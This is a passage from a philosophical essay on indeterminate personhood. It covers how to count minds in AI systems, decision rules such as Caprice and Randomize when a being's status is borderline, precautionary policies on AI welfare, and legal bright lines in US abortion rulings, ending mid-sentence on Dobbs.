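If experience must be either unified or not, there is a sharp line, and one extra connection could turn 201 streams of experience into one while everything the robots did and reported stayed almost the same. Schwitzgebel and Nelson give another case that makes a sharp line harder to accept. In it, 200 robots share a processor that produces 999,999 experiences, and each robot has one faint experience of its own. A switch turns off the faint experiences. If flipping it leaves one mind, a barely noticeable change has removed 199 minds. If there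 are still 200, they all have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same processor.

The number of persons may already be indeterminate in some human cases. The Hogan twins are joined at the head, have overlapping brains and can report each other's sensory experiences, though their personalities differ. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the number of minds might be neither one nor two. Even so, the twins would clearly deserve protection, since there is clearly at least one person.

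### Model, copy or conversation?

It is also unclear what to count in the AI systems that people use today. A company trains a language model, which is a huge set of numbers, and runs many copies of it at once. A copy often works on several conversations at a time, and different copies may answer successive messages in the same conversation. Suppose 1,000 copies of one model are handling 50,000 conversations. If the system has preferences at all, there could be one preference-holder, 1,000 or 50,000.

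This disagreement is mostly about the criterion, like the one between Larmer and Tooley. If a preference is just a stable tendency to choose some things over others, the model is a natural candidate, because its numbers largely fix those tendencies in every copy. If the criterion is which processes share information, as in the case of Aleph, the conversation is a better candidate. What a user types in one conversation normally has no effect on the others, so two conversations are like two robots that have lost contact. They may respond very similarly, but that doesn't make them one, any more than agreeing about everything makes identical twins one person.

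The running copy seems the weakest candidate, although it is what we would count if we counted bodies. Conversations on one copy run on the same machine but share no information, and a conversation can continue on another machine.

Lewis's rule for counting things that almost wholly overlap gives no clear answer for conversations with a language model. Two conversations with the same model use the same billions of numbers and may differ by only a few thousand words, so they are almost identical in the material they use. But no information passes between them, so by that measure they don't overlap at all.

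Even if we agree to count conversations, their number can be vague. Some systems save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones, and some let several programs running the same model exchange messages. As conversations share more information, they become less like people who write letters to each other and more like Aleph and the robots. A user can also go back, change an earlier message and continue from there, so that one conversation becomes two with a shared past.

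The number of persons might differ from the number of things that have preferences. If a person needs a life that lasts, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think, a system that kept its memories for years would be a better candidate for personhood than a short conversation, even if every short conversation had preferences of its own.

Suppose an agent has to respect the system's preferences, and asks in 1,000 conversations whether it minds having the conversation deleted. In 700 of them the answer is yes. If each conversation is a preference-holder, and the answers are reliable, 700 of them mind and 300 don't. If the model is the only preference-holder, there is one being with a mixed preference, or with no settled preference. Asking in more conversations would give a more accurate percentage, but it would not show which description is right.

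## How should an agent choose when a being's status is indeterminate?

A hospital either treats a patient or doesn't, and a company either deletes an AI system or keeps it running. Even when a being is halfway between a person and a thing, somebody has to choose one or the other. The usual theory of choice under uncertainty tells people to weigh each possible result by how likely it is. That advice may not apply when they know everything there is to know about the being and its status is still indeterminate.

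### The broker's offer

Robert Williams approaches the problem through a case of pure self-interest, using a machine imagined by Peter van Inwagen called the Cabinet. A man called Alpha goes in and someone called Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Readers can imagine whatever changes would make this indeterminate on their own view of survival, such as those in the middle of Parfit's Combined Spectrum. Alpha cares only about himself and knows he will soon enter the Cabinet. A broker offers him an investment in which he pays about 100 dollars now and Omega receives thousands. He could instead spend the money on a last party.

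Williams assigns −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to the years afterwards, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party. Only the differences between the totals matter.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | −100 |
| Reject | −100 + 100 + 10 = +10 | −100 + 10 = −90 |

Suppose first that the machine is merely risky, with a 0.5 chance of leaving Alpha unharmed and a 0.5 chance of destroying him and building somebody else. Investing then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and rejecting has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so he should invest.

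With the real Cabinet the four totals stay the same, but nothing justifies the 0.5, because Alpha knows exactly what will happen to each of his cells and memories. For a supervaluationist, surviving on half of the sharpenings does not give him an even chance of survival.

### What could Alpha learn?

Before entering the risky machine, Alpha would benefit from an informant who knew whether he would survive. If the answer was yes, he would invest and get +100. If it was no, he would reject the offer and get −90. Before hearing the answer, he could therefore expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−90) = 5. Without the answer, he could expect at most 0, so it would be worth 5 to him, half as much as the party.

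In the real Cabinet, no informant could supply the answer. Williams remarks that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence all seem out of place once someone knows there is no fact to find. An epistemicist would value the answer, but she wouldn't pay for an investigation either, because she thinks nobody can supply it. The two sides disagree about what to do without the information.

People often don't know whether a case is truly borderline, though, so testing can still be worthwhile. A better scan, for instance, might settle whether a patient is conscious. Testing becomes less worthwhile as the chance of settling the question shrinks.

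### Always, never, above a threshold, or sometimes

Williams suggests finding out how Alpha is disposed to choose by repeating the offer many times, either to exact duplicates of him or to Alpha himself after wiping his memory, with prizes of different sizes. Four patterns stand out:

- He always accepts, whatever the prize.
- He always rejects, whatever the prize.
- He accepts whenever the prize is above a certain threshold, and otherwise rejects.
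- He is inconstant, and sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the very same offer.

Williams argues by elimination for Inconstancy, which looks like the least rational of the four. He assumes, against Parfit, that identity is what matters in survival, so what happens to a later person should affect your self-interested choices if and only if that person is you. If Alpha always rejects, Omega's welfare never affects his choices, so by this principle Omega is not Alpha, and the supposedly indeterminate case is a definite death. If Alpha always accepts, the case is a definite survival.

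The threshold pattern gives Omega's welfare some weight but not full weight. If the party is worth 10 and Alpha uses a weight of 0.5, he will invest whenever the riches are worth more than 20. This weighting makes sense if Alpha doesn't know whether he will survive, as epistemicists hold, or if "Alpha is Omega" is half true, as a degree theorist could say. Williams worked out a view of the second kind for Lewis's account of survival. Anyone who rejects both epistemicism and degree theory is left with inconstancy.

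Williams presents this argument as a sketch of why inconstancy is worth exploring, and it has gaps. Parfit would reject its assumption about identity. The argument also assumes that a pattern of choices reveals a belief. An Alpha who always rejects might know that his survival is indeterminate and have settled on one admissible answer. Each of his rejections is right on the sharpenings on which he dies, and an inconstant Alpha's choices are also each right on only some sharpenings.

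### Caprice and Randomize

To make sense of inconstancy, Williams borrows a rule that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, which says that an act is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Investing is best on sharpenings where Alpha survives, and rejecting is best on the others, so Alpha may do either. But Caprice also allows him to reject every time, so it doesn't explain why he should be inconstant.

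Williams therefore adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the chance of choosing an act should equal the share of sharpenings on which that act is best. If Alpha survives on three sharpenings out of ten, he should have a 0.3 chance of investing.

Neither rule allows hedging. In Williams's example, a patient on the border between life and death could get an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. To add numbers, suppose the excellent treatment is worth 100 to a living patient and takes 40 away from the care of others, while the mediocre one is worth 50 and takes away 5.

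| Treatment | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | +60 | −40 | 10 |
| Mediocre | +45 | −5 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors who didn't know whether the patient was alive should choose the mediocre treatment. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, the mediocre treatment is not best on any sharpening, so Caprice rules it out. The doctors must choose arbitrarily between the best care and none. Williams accepts this and calls it the most characteristic feature of his account.

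This is hard to believe. Suppose the mediocre treatment improves until it is worth +59 if the patient is alive and −1 if the patient is dead, so that it is within one point of the best option on every sharpening. Caprice still forbids it, but permits the excellent treatment, which may be 40 points worse than the best option, and no treatment, which may be 60 points worse. Because Caprice depends only on which act is best, and not on by how much, it seems to leave out something doctors should care about. People who want partial protection for embryos could make the same objection.

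### When one choice follows another

Caprice can also leave Alpha worse off when he has to choose more than once. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels Omega's riches. The refund would pay for a mediocre party, worth 5. If Alpha will not survive, he should take it, because the riches will go to somebody else. Caprice therefore allows him to invest and then cancel, which gives him +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Rejecting the first offer would have given him +10 or −90, so he is 5 points worse off on every sharpening. If he follows Randomize separately each time, with even chances, he invests and then cancels a quarter of the time.

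The problem also arises without indeterminacy. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, a reasonable person has a range of probabilities instead of an exact one, for instance about the economy several years from now. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, used a puzzle about successive choices to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people without exact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, found an acceptable rule that escapes Elga's puzzle, then constructed a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to escape.

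Williams's remedy is a scoreboard that initially lists every sharpening. After each choice, Alpha crosses off the sharpenings on which that choice was wrong. When he invests, he crosses off those on which he dies. Canceling would be foolish on all the remaining sharpenings, so he keeps the investment.

Because of the scoreboard, the order of questions matters. Suppose a doctor follows Randomize with ten sharpenings of "person", which start at weeks 20 to 29. If she has given no earlier answers, her chance of saying that a fetus at week 27 is a person is 8/10. If she has examined the same fetus every week since week 20 and said no each time, only the sharpenings that start at weeks 27, 28 and 29 are left. The fetus is a person on just one of them, so her chance of saying yes falls to 1/3. If she had instead worked backwards from week 29 and said yes each time down to week 23, her chance of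 saying yes at week 22 would be 3/4, compared with 3/10 if she had given no earlier answers.

Williams points out that this captures the pressure people feel to repeat their last answer as they move along a sorites series. He is less sure that the exact chances are right. People who finally change their answer also tend to go back and change their last few answers, which the scoreboard doesn't allow.

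### Keeping a record or making up one's mind

In comments on an early version of Williams's paper, Elga raised a different objection. Suppose the broker also offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 point, to wait five minutes and then choose. Alpha loses nothing by waiting and can still choose either option, so he should obviously take the money. But he knows that he will later choose at random, with even chances of investing and rejecting. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 he gets by investing now. If he is not Omega, it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is less than the −90 he gets by rejecting now. Waiting is not best on any sharpening, so Caprice forbids it.

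Williams considers several answers and thinks two are stable. One is pragmatic bookkeeping. On each sharpening there is a best plan for all the choices Alpha might ever face. If he is Omega, the best plan is to wait and then invest, which is worth 101. If he isn't, the best plan is to wait and then reject, which is worth −89. Both plans begin with waiting, so he should wait. Alpha remains undecided about whether he will survive and merely keeps track of which plans his actions have ruled out. The drawback is that we normally explain a choice by what someone believes and wants at the time, not by its place in an enormous plan that no human could draw up.

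The other answer is that Alpha makes up his mind. When he invests, he comes to believe that he is Omega, although he has no grounds for this and could as easily have come to believe the opposite. To get the right result about waiting, Williams supposes that Alpha expects to act rationally in five minutes. On the sharpenings where he is Omega, acting rationally means investing, so he should be certain that he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the others, he should be certain that he will reject the offer, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is the better choice in both cases. But Alpha must then be certain, on each sharpening, of something he knows has only an even chance of happening.

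Williams is attracted to the second answer but doesn't want his account to depend on it. That answer is uncomfortable when a being's status is at stake. If a company's managers decided to delete a borderline AI system, the decision itself would lead them to believe that they had killed nobody. Williams concedes that beliefs formed this way are unreliable, and he thinks this is why such decisions are distressing. But the managers may not be distressed, and they have little motive to re-examine a belief that suits them so well.

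On either answer, Alpha may not decide by tossing a coin, even if the broker pays him an extra point to do so. The toss is worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't, so it is never the best option. Yet he may choose at random in his own mind, with exactly the same chances. Williams admits that this is puzzling, but he says that if Alpha chooses to invest, he has taken a side and can rule out some sharpenings. If he tosses a coin instead, he hasn't taken a side, and he still has no reason to refuse the broker's later offer to cancel.

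### The spoon and the fork

Alpha's choice concerned only his own interests. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, adds moral versions in which Alpha is a woman. In one, she can have a holiday now if Omega does hard labour later, by force if necessary. If she is Omega, she will do the labour for her own holiday, and if she isn't, she is making someone else do it. She can avoid the doubt by refusing. In another version, she gets the benefits regardless and must choose whether Omega or a bystander, Beta, does the labour, which would be twice as hard and last twice as long for Omega. She ought to choose Omega if she is Omega, and otherwise Beta, who would suffer less, so neither choice is clearly right.

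She also shouldn't accept the holiday deal on one occasion and make Beta work on another. The first choice is right only if she is Omega and the second only if she isn't, so no sharpening makes both choices right. A company would be in the same position if it refused to hand over an AI system because the system was a person, and then deleted it because it wasn't.

In his survey of moral choice under indeterminacy, Williams sorts the possible advice into three groups. One group comes from theories that treat indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. Epistemicism is the best-known of these, but Williams thinks a better candidate is the theory of metaphysical indeterminacy he developed with Barnes, as Barnes and Ross Cameron apply it to the future. Even if it is unsettled today whether floods will halt the trains tomorrow, we are unsure about it in the ordinary way and plan accordingly. The comparison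 is limited, because tomorrow will settle whether floods halt the trains, but no later event will settle whether Alpha was Omega.

A second group of theorists changes ordinary logic or the ordinary view of truth. Gap theorists hold that a borderline claim is neither true nor false, glut theorists that it is both, and degree theorists that it is true to some degree. These views suggest counting borderline cases in a total not at all, in full, or as fractions, respectively. The third approach, mind-making, permits any choice that is not determinately wrong.

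Williams tests these theories with an example. You have promised to bring a bird something blue, and you have only a blue spoon and a fork on the border between green and blue. You should obviously take the spoon.

Gap theorists have trouble explaining why an agent may choose either of two borderline options. They can't say that you may do something only if it is true that you may, because that would rule out every option when all of them are borderline. They do better to say that you may do anything unless it is true that you must not. Suppose you are asked to bring something blue, and a fork is one of two borderline blue things you could bring. It is not true that you must not bring the fork, because it is not true that the fork fails to be blue. The same holds for the other object, so you may bring either one.

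Glut theorists have the opposite difficulty. They think each borderline option is both permissible and impermissible. If they forbid every impermissible option, there may again be no options left, so they should allow every permissible option, even if it is also impermissible. That includes the fork, so they too have to treat the spoon and the fork alike.

Swapping the rules doesn't help. Suppose you must choose between the borderline fork and a red knife. You should take the fork. But a gap theorist who allows only what is truly permissible has to forbid both, and so does a glut theorist who forbids whatever is truly impermissible.

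I think this defeats these rules more clearly than it defeats the theories behind them.

A gap theorist could rank truly permissible options first, borderline ones next and truly impermissible ones last, and a glut theorist could do something similar. Both would still need a reason for the ranking, since the fork breaks no rule they have accepted.

Degree theorists can justify choosing the spoon by saying that you should choose whichever option is permissible to the highest degree. The spoon is permissible to degree 1, the fork to some degree in between and the knife to degree 0. But the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be right, is known to be bad. Suppose a doctor has one drug that is sure to relieve a patient and two others, one of which would cure him and one of which would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the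 safe drug, even though it is certainly not the best of the three.

According to mind-making, bringing the fork is permissible because it is not determinately wrong. But someone who brings it has to make a groundless judgement that it is blue, and a person who wants to do right reliably will avoid such judgements when she can. She therefore prefers the spoon to the fork, and the fork to the knife. This is sensible, though it explains her preference by her character rather than by the acts themselves, and a gap theorist might give the same explanation.

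### Would a small bonus settle it?

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a test for whether the options are tied in a hard choice between different values, such as art and the relief of suffering. The test adds a small bonus to one option, which would break a tie. If you don't care whether you donate to a charity by Visa or by Mastercard, and Visa offers to add 0.5 per cent to the donation, you should use Visa. But if you are torn between repaying a loan and sending the money to your home village in an emergency, adding 0.5 per cent to the donation doesn't settle the choice, so the options were not tied.

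Williams thinks these choices are hard because it is indeterminate how much each value counts. His example is a choice between two charities. Giving to an arts charity does 20 units of good for art, and giving to a homeless charity does 25 units of good for homeless people. Suppose the correct weight for art is between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to the relief of suffering, but it is indeterminate exactly where in that range it falls.

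- At 0.4, the arts charity scores 8 and the homeless charity 15.
- At 0.6, the arts charity scores 12 and the homeless charity 10.

A bonus of 1 for the arts charity changes its scores to 9 and 13, and it is still indeterminate which charity is better.

Indeterminate status passes the same test. If Beta's labour shrinks from a day to 23 hours, choosing Beta is still wrong if Alpha is Omega and still right if she isn't. Someone with an exact probability that Alpha is Omega would be torn only if the options tied exactly. With a probability of 0.5, for example, the broker's riches tie with the party when they are worth exactly 20, and at 21 the choice is easy. The test is therefore evidence against treating doubt about a borderline person as a single exact probability. It isn't evidence against every kind of ordinary uncertainty, because someone with a range of probabilities could also remain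 torn.

Chang denies that hard choices are cases of vagueness. If someone has to classify a man with little hair as "bald" or "not bald", she says, no doubt remains afterwards about whether the choice was correct. Williams replies that nothing important depended on that classification. When somebody's forced labour depends on it, deciding by coin toss seems callous, and the doubt does remain.

### An AI system that stops to ask

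Suppose an AI system that manages a company's computers has to free some storage space. One of the stored programs is a borderline person, since it counts as a person on only three of ten sharpenings (ways of making "person" precise). The system stops and asks a human manager whether to delete the program.

Asking the manager is the right response to many doubts. She may know, for example, whether anyone still uses a file. But if the system already has a complete description of the program, and the case is truly borderline, she can't find out anything more. Her answer is a decision, not evidence about what the program is. With each approval, a system that mistook her answers for evidence would become more confident that such programs are not persons, although it had learned only what she wanted.

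Her decision can still be a good reason to act. She may have the authority to decide and can be held responsible for the result. But the system should tell her that it is asking for a decision rather than a fact, or she may pass the question to a technician who treats it as a technical one. If the system isn't sure that the case is borderline, asking someone who knows more about how the program works may well produce evidence.

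The problem is worse when the system has many copies. Suppose 1,000 copies each find a program of this kind and follow Randomize. About 300 programs survive and about 700 don't, although nothing about the programs explains the difference. This is inconstancy in Williams's sense, since he detects it by imagining duplicates of Alpha who choose differently. His scoreboard keeps one agent consistent over time, but it doesn't make different agents agree.

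When two doctors resolve the same borderline case in opposite ways, a neutral observer has no basis for criticising either of them, but on the mind-making view each must think that the other acted wrongly. If we count copies that work for one company as a single agent, that agent has acted wrongly on every sharpening. If the programs are persons, it killed 700 of them, and if they are not, it wasted space on 300. An agent who invests and then cancels makes the same mistake. It may also be indeterminate whether the copies are one agent or many.

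The company can avoid this by having the decision made once and recorded where every copy will consult it. The 1,000 programs are then either all kept or all deleted. If the single decision follows Randomize, each program's chance of survival is still 0.3, but there is a 0.7 chance that the company deletes all of them. Anyone who finds that alarming has a reason to prefer a cautious rule to a random one.

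Williams's ban on coin tosses would also be difficult to apply to such a system, because language models usually pick their words using random numbers. One could describe this as the system choosing at random, which he allows, or as consulting a randomising device, which he forbids. The better description may depend on how engineers built the software, and it is hard to see why that should matter to the program that faces deletion.

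## How do precautionary rules treat beings of doubtful status?

Precautionary rules require people to protect a being before anyone has shown that it needs protection. Their appeal is that they prevent grave mistakes. For example, a company that kept every borderline program could not kill a person by deleting one. The philosophers who proposed such rules were mostly thinking of ignorance. We may not know whether a crab feels pain, but if it does, boiling it alive hurts it whether or not the cook knows. It is less clear what precaution requires when a being's status is indeterminate, so that there is no hidden fact to be ignorant of.

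### How much doubt is enough?

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that we should never simply presume that sentience is absent where it could realistically be present. He tells the story of Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her clinician presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful the treatment had been.

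In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch recommends asking whether a being is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. A being that falls short, but might qualify after more research, is an investigation priority if human activity affects it in ways that may call for precautions. Adult insects and human fetuses from the start of the second trimester are sentience candidates, and nematodes are investigation priorities.

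A fetus can be a candidate for sentience without being a candidate for personhood. Birch says abortion does not become wrong when the fetus becomes sentient, because the ethics of abortion depend mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy. In his framework, a second-trimester fetus that needs surgery may have a claim to pain relief even if its personhood is unsettled.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, apply a similar standard to machines. They argue that AI companies have a responsibility to start addressing the issue because there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or "robustly agentic" (roughly, able to pursue goals in a demanding sense). Some philosophers set an even lower threshold. They think a being deserves some consideration if its chance of being conscious is not negligible, and they would accept one in a thousand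 as enough. They compare this to drunk driving, which is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone.

### How much should caution cost?

People who agree on when to take precautions can still disagree about how much to sacrifice. Birch argues that precautions should be proportionate. In his view, we must not cause gratuitous suffering, but suffering is not gratuitous if it occurs in a defensible activity despite proportionate attempts to prevent it. He wants citizens' panels to judge what is proportionate by debating whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. He suggests that the panels consider banning octopus farming, and he proposes a licence and a code of practice for companies trying to build AI systems that would be sentience candidates.

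Precautionary rules that require only a non-negligible chance of consciousness can count the possible harm in two ways. Suppose that deleting an AI system would be as bad as killing a human if the system is conscious, and that the chance of this is one in a thousand. Under strict precaution, we assume that the harm will happen and ask whether the benefits of deletion outweigh a death. If we weigh the harm by its probability instead, deletion counts as a thousandth of a death. Under strict precaution, a system just above the threshold counts in full, while one just below it counts for nothing. The exact threshold matters little if we weigh by probability, because systems near it count for very little anyway.

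Precautionary rules also have to account for the mistake of treating a being that feels nothing as if it were sentient. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks Birch to justify more fully why he gives priority to avoiding the opposite mistake, under-attribution. He also wants Birch to distinguish between forms of risk aversion, since they lead to different policies.

### Learning that a case is borderline

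All these rules seem to assume that there is a fact about the being that we don't know. Suppose biologists think there is a 10 per cent chance that crabs are sentient and a 90 per cent chance that they are not, and they take precautions. Later they discover that crabs are borderline cases of sentience, in the sense that Schwitzgebel defended. The chance that crabs are definitely sentient has fallen from 10 per cent to zero. If the rule protects only beings that have some chance of being definitely sentient, the biologists should stop protecting crabs, even though crabs have turned out to be closer to sentience than they thought likely.

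Epistemicists avoid this result because they think a borderline crab may still be sentient. Everyone else has to amend the rule to also cover beings that are neither definitely sentient nor definitely not. Birch could add this to his definition fairly easily, but his panels would then have to judge how much suffering is at stake when it is indeterminate whether there is any. People who weigh by probability have a harder problem because they no longer have a probability to multiply by.

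### Staying out of the unclear zone

Another approach is to avoid creating beings of doubtful status. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* proposes four policies for designing AI, two of which are precautionary because moral theory and the science of consciousness are so uncertain. Their Design Policy of the Excluded Middle is to avoid creating AI systems if it is unclear whether they would deserve moral consideration similar to that of human beings. Under this policy, developers would either build systems that are clearly persons and treat them as persons, or build systems that are clearly not persons.

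This policy applies no matter how much is lost by following it. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) concedes that it might forbid some of the most advanced AI projects for as long as scientists disagree about consciousness, and that it would work only if companies and governments cooperated to an unlikely degree. It could also prevent beings with very good lives from existing.

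Schwitzgebel and Garza meant their policy of not building systems of doubtful status for cases of ignorance, but it works at least as well for indeterminacy, because a developer who doesn't build a system needn't decide whether it would have been a person. The two cases differ in how the policy might end. If the status of some systems is merely unknown, research may one day show that they are safe to build. If it is indeterminate, research can only confirm that, and to go further developers would have to skip these systems and build ones that are clearly persons.

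It may be impossible to create a clear person directly. If a system gained its capacities gradually during training, it would first pass through an unclear stage, as the embryo in Dougherty's incubator does. A similar rule for human beings would forbid having children, at least on the criteria by which a fetus becomes a person gradually. Parents could answer that they don't mean to leave the child at the unclear stage. A developer could say the same only if it had committed itself to finishing the training.

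In *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that an AI system could create persons unintentionally. The system may simulate people to predict what they will do, and he argues that the most accurate simulations may be detailed enough to be persons themselves. A system that tested and discarded a trillion such simulations might have killed a trillion people.

Yudkowsky's solution is a test to run on each model before using it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Nonperson predicate* entry gives the two possible results as "Don't know" and "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless models, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a model that is a person. As a result, the AI system would have to give up some of its best methods of prediction. Yudkowsky hoped that simple tests would clear most models quickly, so that the system would rarely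 need a more specific one. He admitted that he had only trivial tests of this kind, such as one that never clears anything, which would meet the requirement but be useless.

One reader of the post asked whether we should expect a test to flip from "person" to "not a person" somewhere as we take a human apart atom by atom. Yudkowsky's test can have an exact cutoff without finding the boundary of personhood, as long as everything it clears is well inside the range of clear non-persons. Prijić-Samaržija defended a generous margin for embryo research on similar grounds. Another reader pointed out that few beings today are ambiguous, because most of the intermediate ones don't exist. However, an AI system searching for good models of people could create them in enormous numbers.

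Yudkowsky treats our difficulty with consciousness as a confusion in our own thinking, so he too seems to expect an answer. But his test can also handle cases that have none. A model that is a person on three of ten sharpenings is not definitely a non-person, so the test should not clear it. The result "don't know" would wrongly suggest that there was more to find out, but the AI system would still avoid the model.

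### Precaution without an unknown fact

These policies tell developers what not to build, but they are no help to someone who already has to decide about a borderline being. Williams mentions a more general way of carrying precaution over. It starts from a principle called moral safety:

1. If it would be wrong to bring about a certain outcome, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about.
2. Extended to indeterminacy: if it would be wrong to bring about a certain outcome, it is also wrong to bring about a situation that is not determinately free of it.

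Killing a person is wrong. On three of the ten sharpenings used earlier, a fetus at week 22 is a person, so it is indeterminate whether ending the pregnancy would kill a person, and the second principle forbids it. At week 20, a single sharpening is enough to give the fetus full protection. At week 15 the fetus is determinately not a person, so this objection to abortion does not arise. Williams does not develop the idea, but he cites Roy Sorensen's 1991 discussion of vagueness and abortion.

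Anyone who accepts the first principle needs a further reason to accept the second. We avoid risks because the bad outcome may happen. But McBrayer observed that there is no hidden fact about a borderline fetus's status to be cautious about, unless epistemicists are right.

Another difficulty is that ordinary risks vary in size. Everyone who drives risks killing somebody, so the first principle is believable only if it leaves out small enough risks or lets other considerations outweigh them. The second principle would need a similar exception, but it is hard to say what a small amount of indeterminacy is, because the share of sharpenings isn't a probability.

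The second principle could instead be a separate moral commitment. Its opposite is mind-making, which permits whatever is not determinately wrong. Supervaluationism does not settle which to adopt. Someone could reasonably be strict about killing and lenient about promises to bring a bird blue objects, because killing a person is much worse than disappointing the bird.

### When caution pulls both ways

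The second principle gives a clear answer only if one option is determinately free of wrongdoing. Suppose that continuing a pregnancy past week 22 will permanently damage a woman's kidneys. Consider two rules:

- Don't kill one person to spare another this kind of damage.
- Don't make a person suffer this kind of damage for the sake of something that isn't a person.

If the doctor ends the pregnancy, she breaks the first rule on the three sharpenings that count the fetus as a person, and if she refuses, she breaks the second rule on the other seven. Neither choice is determinately free of wrongdoing, so the principle forbids both. A gap theorist who permits only what is truly permissible faces the same problem in the case of the fork and the red knife.

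Killing may be worse than refusing to help, so that only the first rule deserves such strict protection, but this argument rests on the difference between killing and refusing rather than on caution. Someone who thinks that the woman's claim over her own body takes priority would protect the second rule instead, and would be no less cautious. The indeterminacy concerns the fetus's status, not whether the woman is a person or whether she will be harmed.

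Schwitzgebel describes a similar conflict over AI systems, which he calls the Full Rights Dilemma. A system has "debatable personhood" if it is reasonable to think it might be a person and also reasonable to think it might fall far short. If we deny such systems full rights and they are persons, we may be enslaving and killing people, perhaps by the billion. He says that deleting a system with a 15 per cent chance of being a person to save ten dollars a month is like rolling a die for a streaming subscription when someone nearby will die if it lands on 1.

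But granting full rights could also be disastrous. If a fire threatens five humans and six robots that might be persons, and we can save only one group, equal rights seem to require saving the robots, even though they may not be conscious. Large numbers of such systems could also sway elections, and people could no longer freely switch off a dangerous machine. Even safety tests might be unethical, since testers often want to see how a system behaves when it mistakes an artificial environment for the real world.

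Schwitzgebel considers weighting rights by the probability that a being is a person. If we must choose between saving five humans and six robots, and each robot has a 15 per cent chance of being a person, the robots together count as 0.9 of a person and we save the humans. With 34 or more robots, we save the robots. His essay *Debatable AI Persons* describes what this weighting could mean in law. An AI system with a 15 per cent chance of being a person might have 15 per cent of a vote and pay an 85 per cent tax on its income, and someone who killed it might get 15 per cent of the usual penalty. He rejects this compromise as a solution because if the systems are persons, we are still oppressing them, and if they are not, we may still let five people die to save a hundred machines.

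This objection depends on the doubt being ordinary ignorance. Schwitzgebel says the doubt he has in mind is "not just due to haziness around a borderline case", and that other communities, or our future selves, might know whether the system is a person. Suppose instead that everybody knows the system is a borderline person. If full status and none are the only grades, partial rights are still wrong on every sharpening, like the mediocre treatment for the patient on the border of death. But if status comes in amounts, as Gillespie thought, a borderline person may really deserve less than full protection and more than none. The system would then be owed partial rights, in an amount that depends on its capacities and not on anyone's confidence. We would still have to choose between the humans and the hundred robots, but it could no longer turn out that the robots we saved had no moral status.

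### Welfare work at AI companies

Some of this thinking has reached the companies that build AI systems. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) notes that Anthropic has hired its first AI welfare researcher, but it considers devoting significant resources to the subject premature while AI is causing present harms such as bias and disinformation. Kyle Fish, a co-author of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, lists Anthropic among his affiliations.

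The phrase "realistic possibility" in that report implies that there is a fact we don't know. Schwitzgebel's book *AI and Consciousness* similarly argues that we don't know whether AI systems will be conscious, and that we won't know before we have made thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. The natural response for a company that accepts this is to fund research and take inexpensive precautions in the meantime. But the research might show that a model is a borderline case of consciousness. The company would then have to decide whether to protect every system that is not determinately unconscious, or to allow itself any action that is not determinately wrong.

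## What do legal bright lines settle?

Lawmakers often deal with a vague word by choosing one exact line. People mature gradually, but a fixed voting age lets an official decide who may vote by checking a date. In supervaluationist terms, the law stipulates one sharpening of "adult" and ignores the others. Such a line settles what people may do. It is a separate question whether the line also reflects anything about the beings on either side of it, and the laws on abortion, embryo research, death and artificial intelligence suggest different answers.

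### Viability

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court declined to settle when life begins. It noted that physicians tended to focus on conception, live birth or viability, the point at which a fetus is potentially able to live outside the womb with artificial help. It held that a state could ban abortion only after viability, and not if the woman's life or health was at stake. The reason it gave was that a viable fetus can presumably have a meaningful life outside the womb. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, had first favoured the end of the first trimester as the cutoff. Beck's *The Essential Holding of Casey* quotes a 1972 memo in which Blackmun called that point arbitrary and said that quickening or viability might be equally arbitrary.

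In the main opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), three justices kept the legal line for abortion at viability. They wrote that legislatures may draw lines that look arbitrary without defending them, but that courts have to justify theirs. They argued that from viability onwards a second life can exist independently, that no other line is more workable, and that a woman who has not acted by then has in some broad sense consented to the state's intervention. They knew that medical progress would move the line, but thought this imprecision tolerable.

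Thirty years later the US Supreme Court (2022) overruled both decisions. The case concerned a Mississippi law that, according to the National Constitution Center's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, banned most abortions after 15 weeks. The majority made three complaints about viability:

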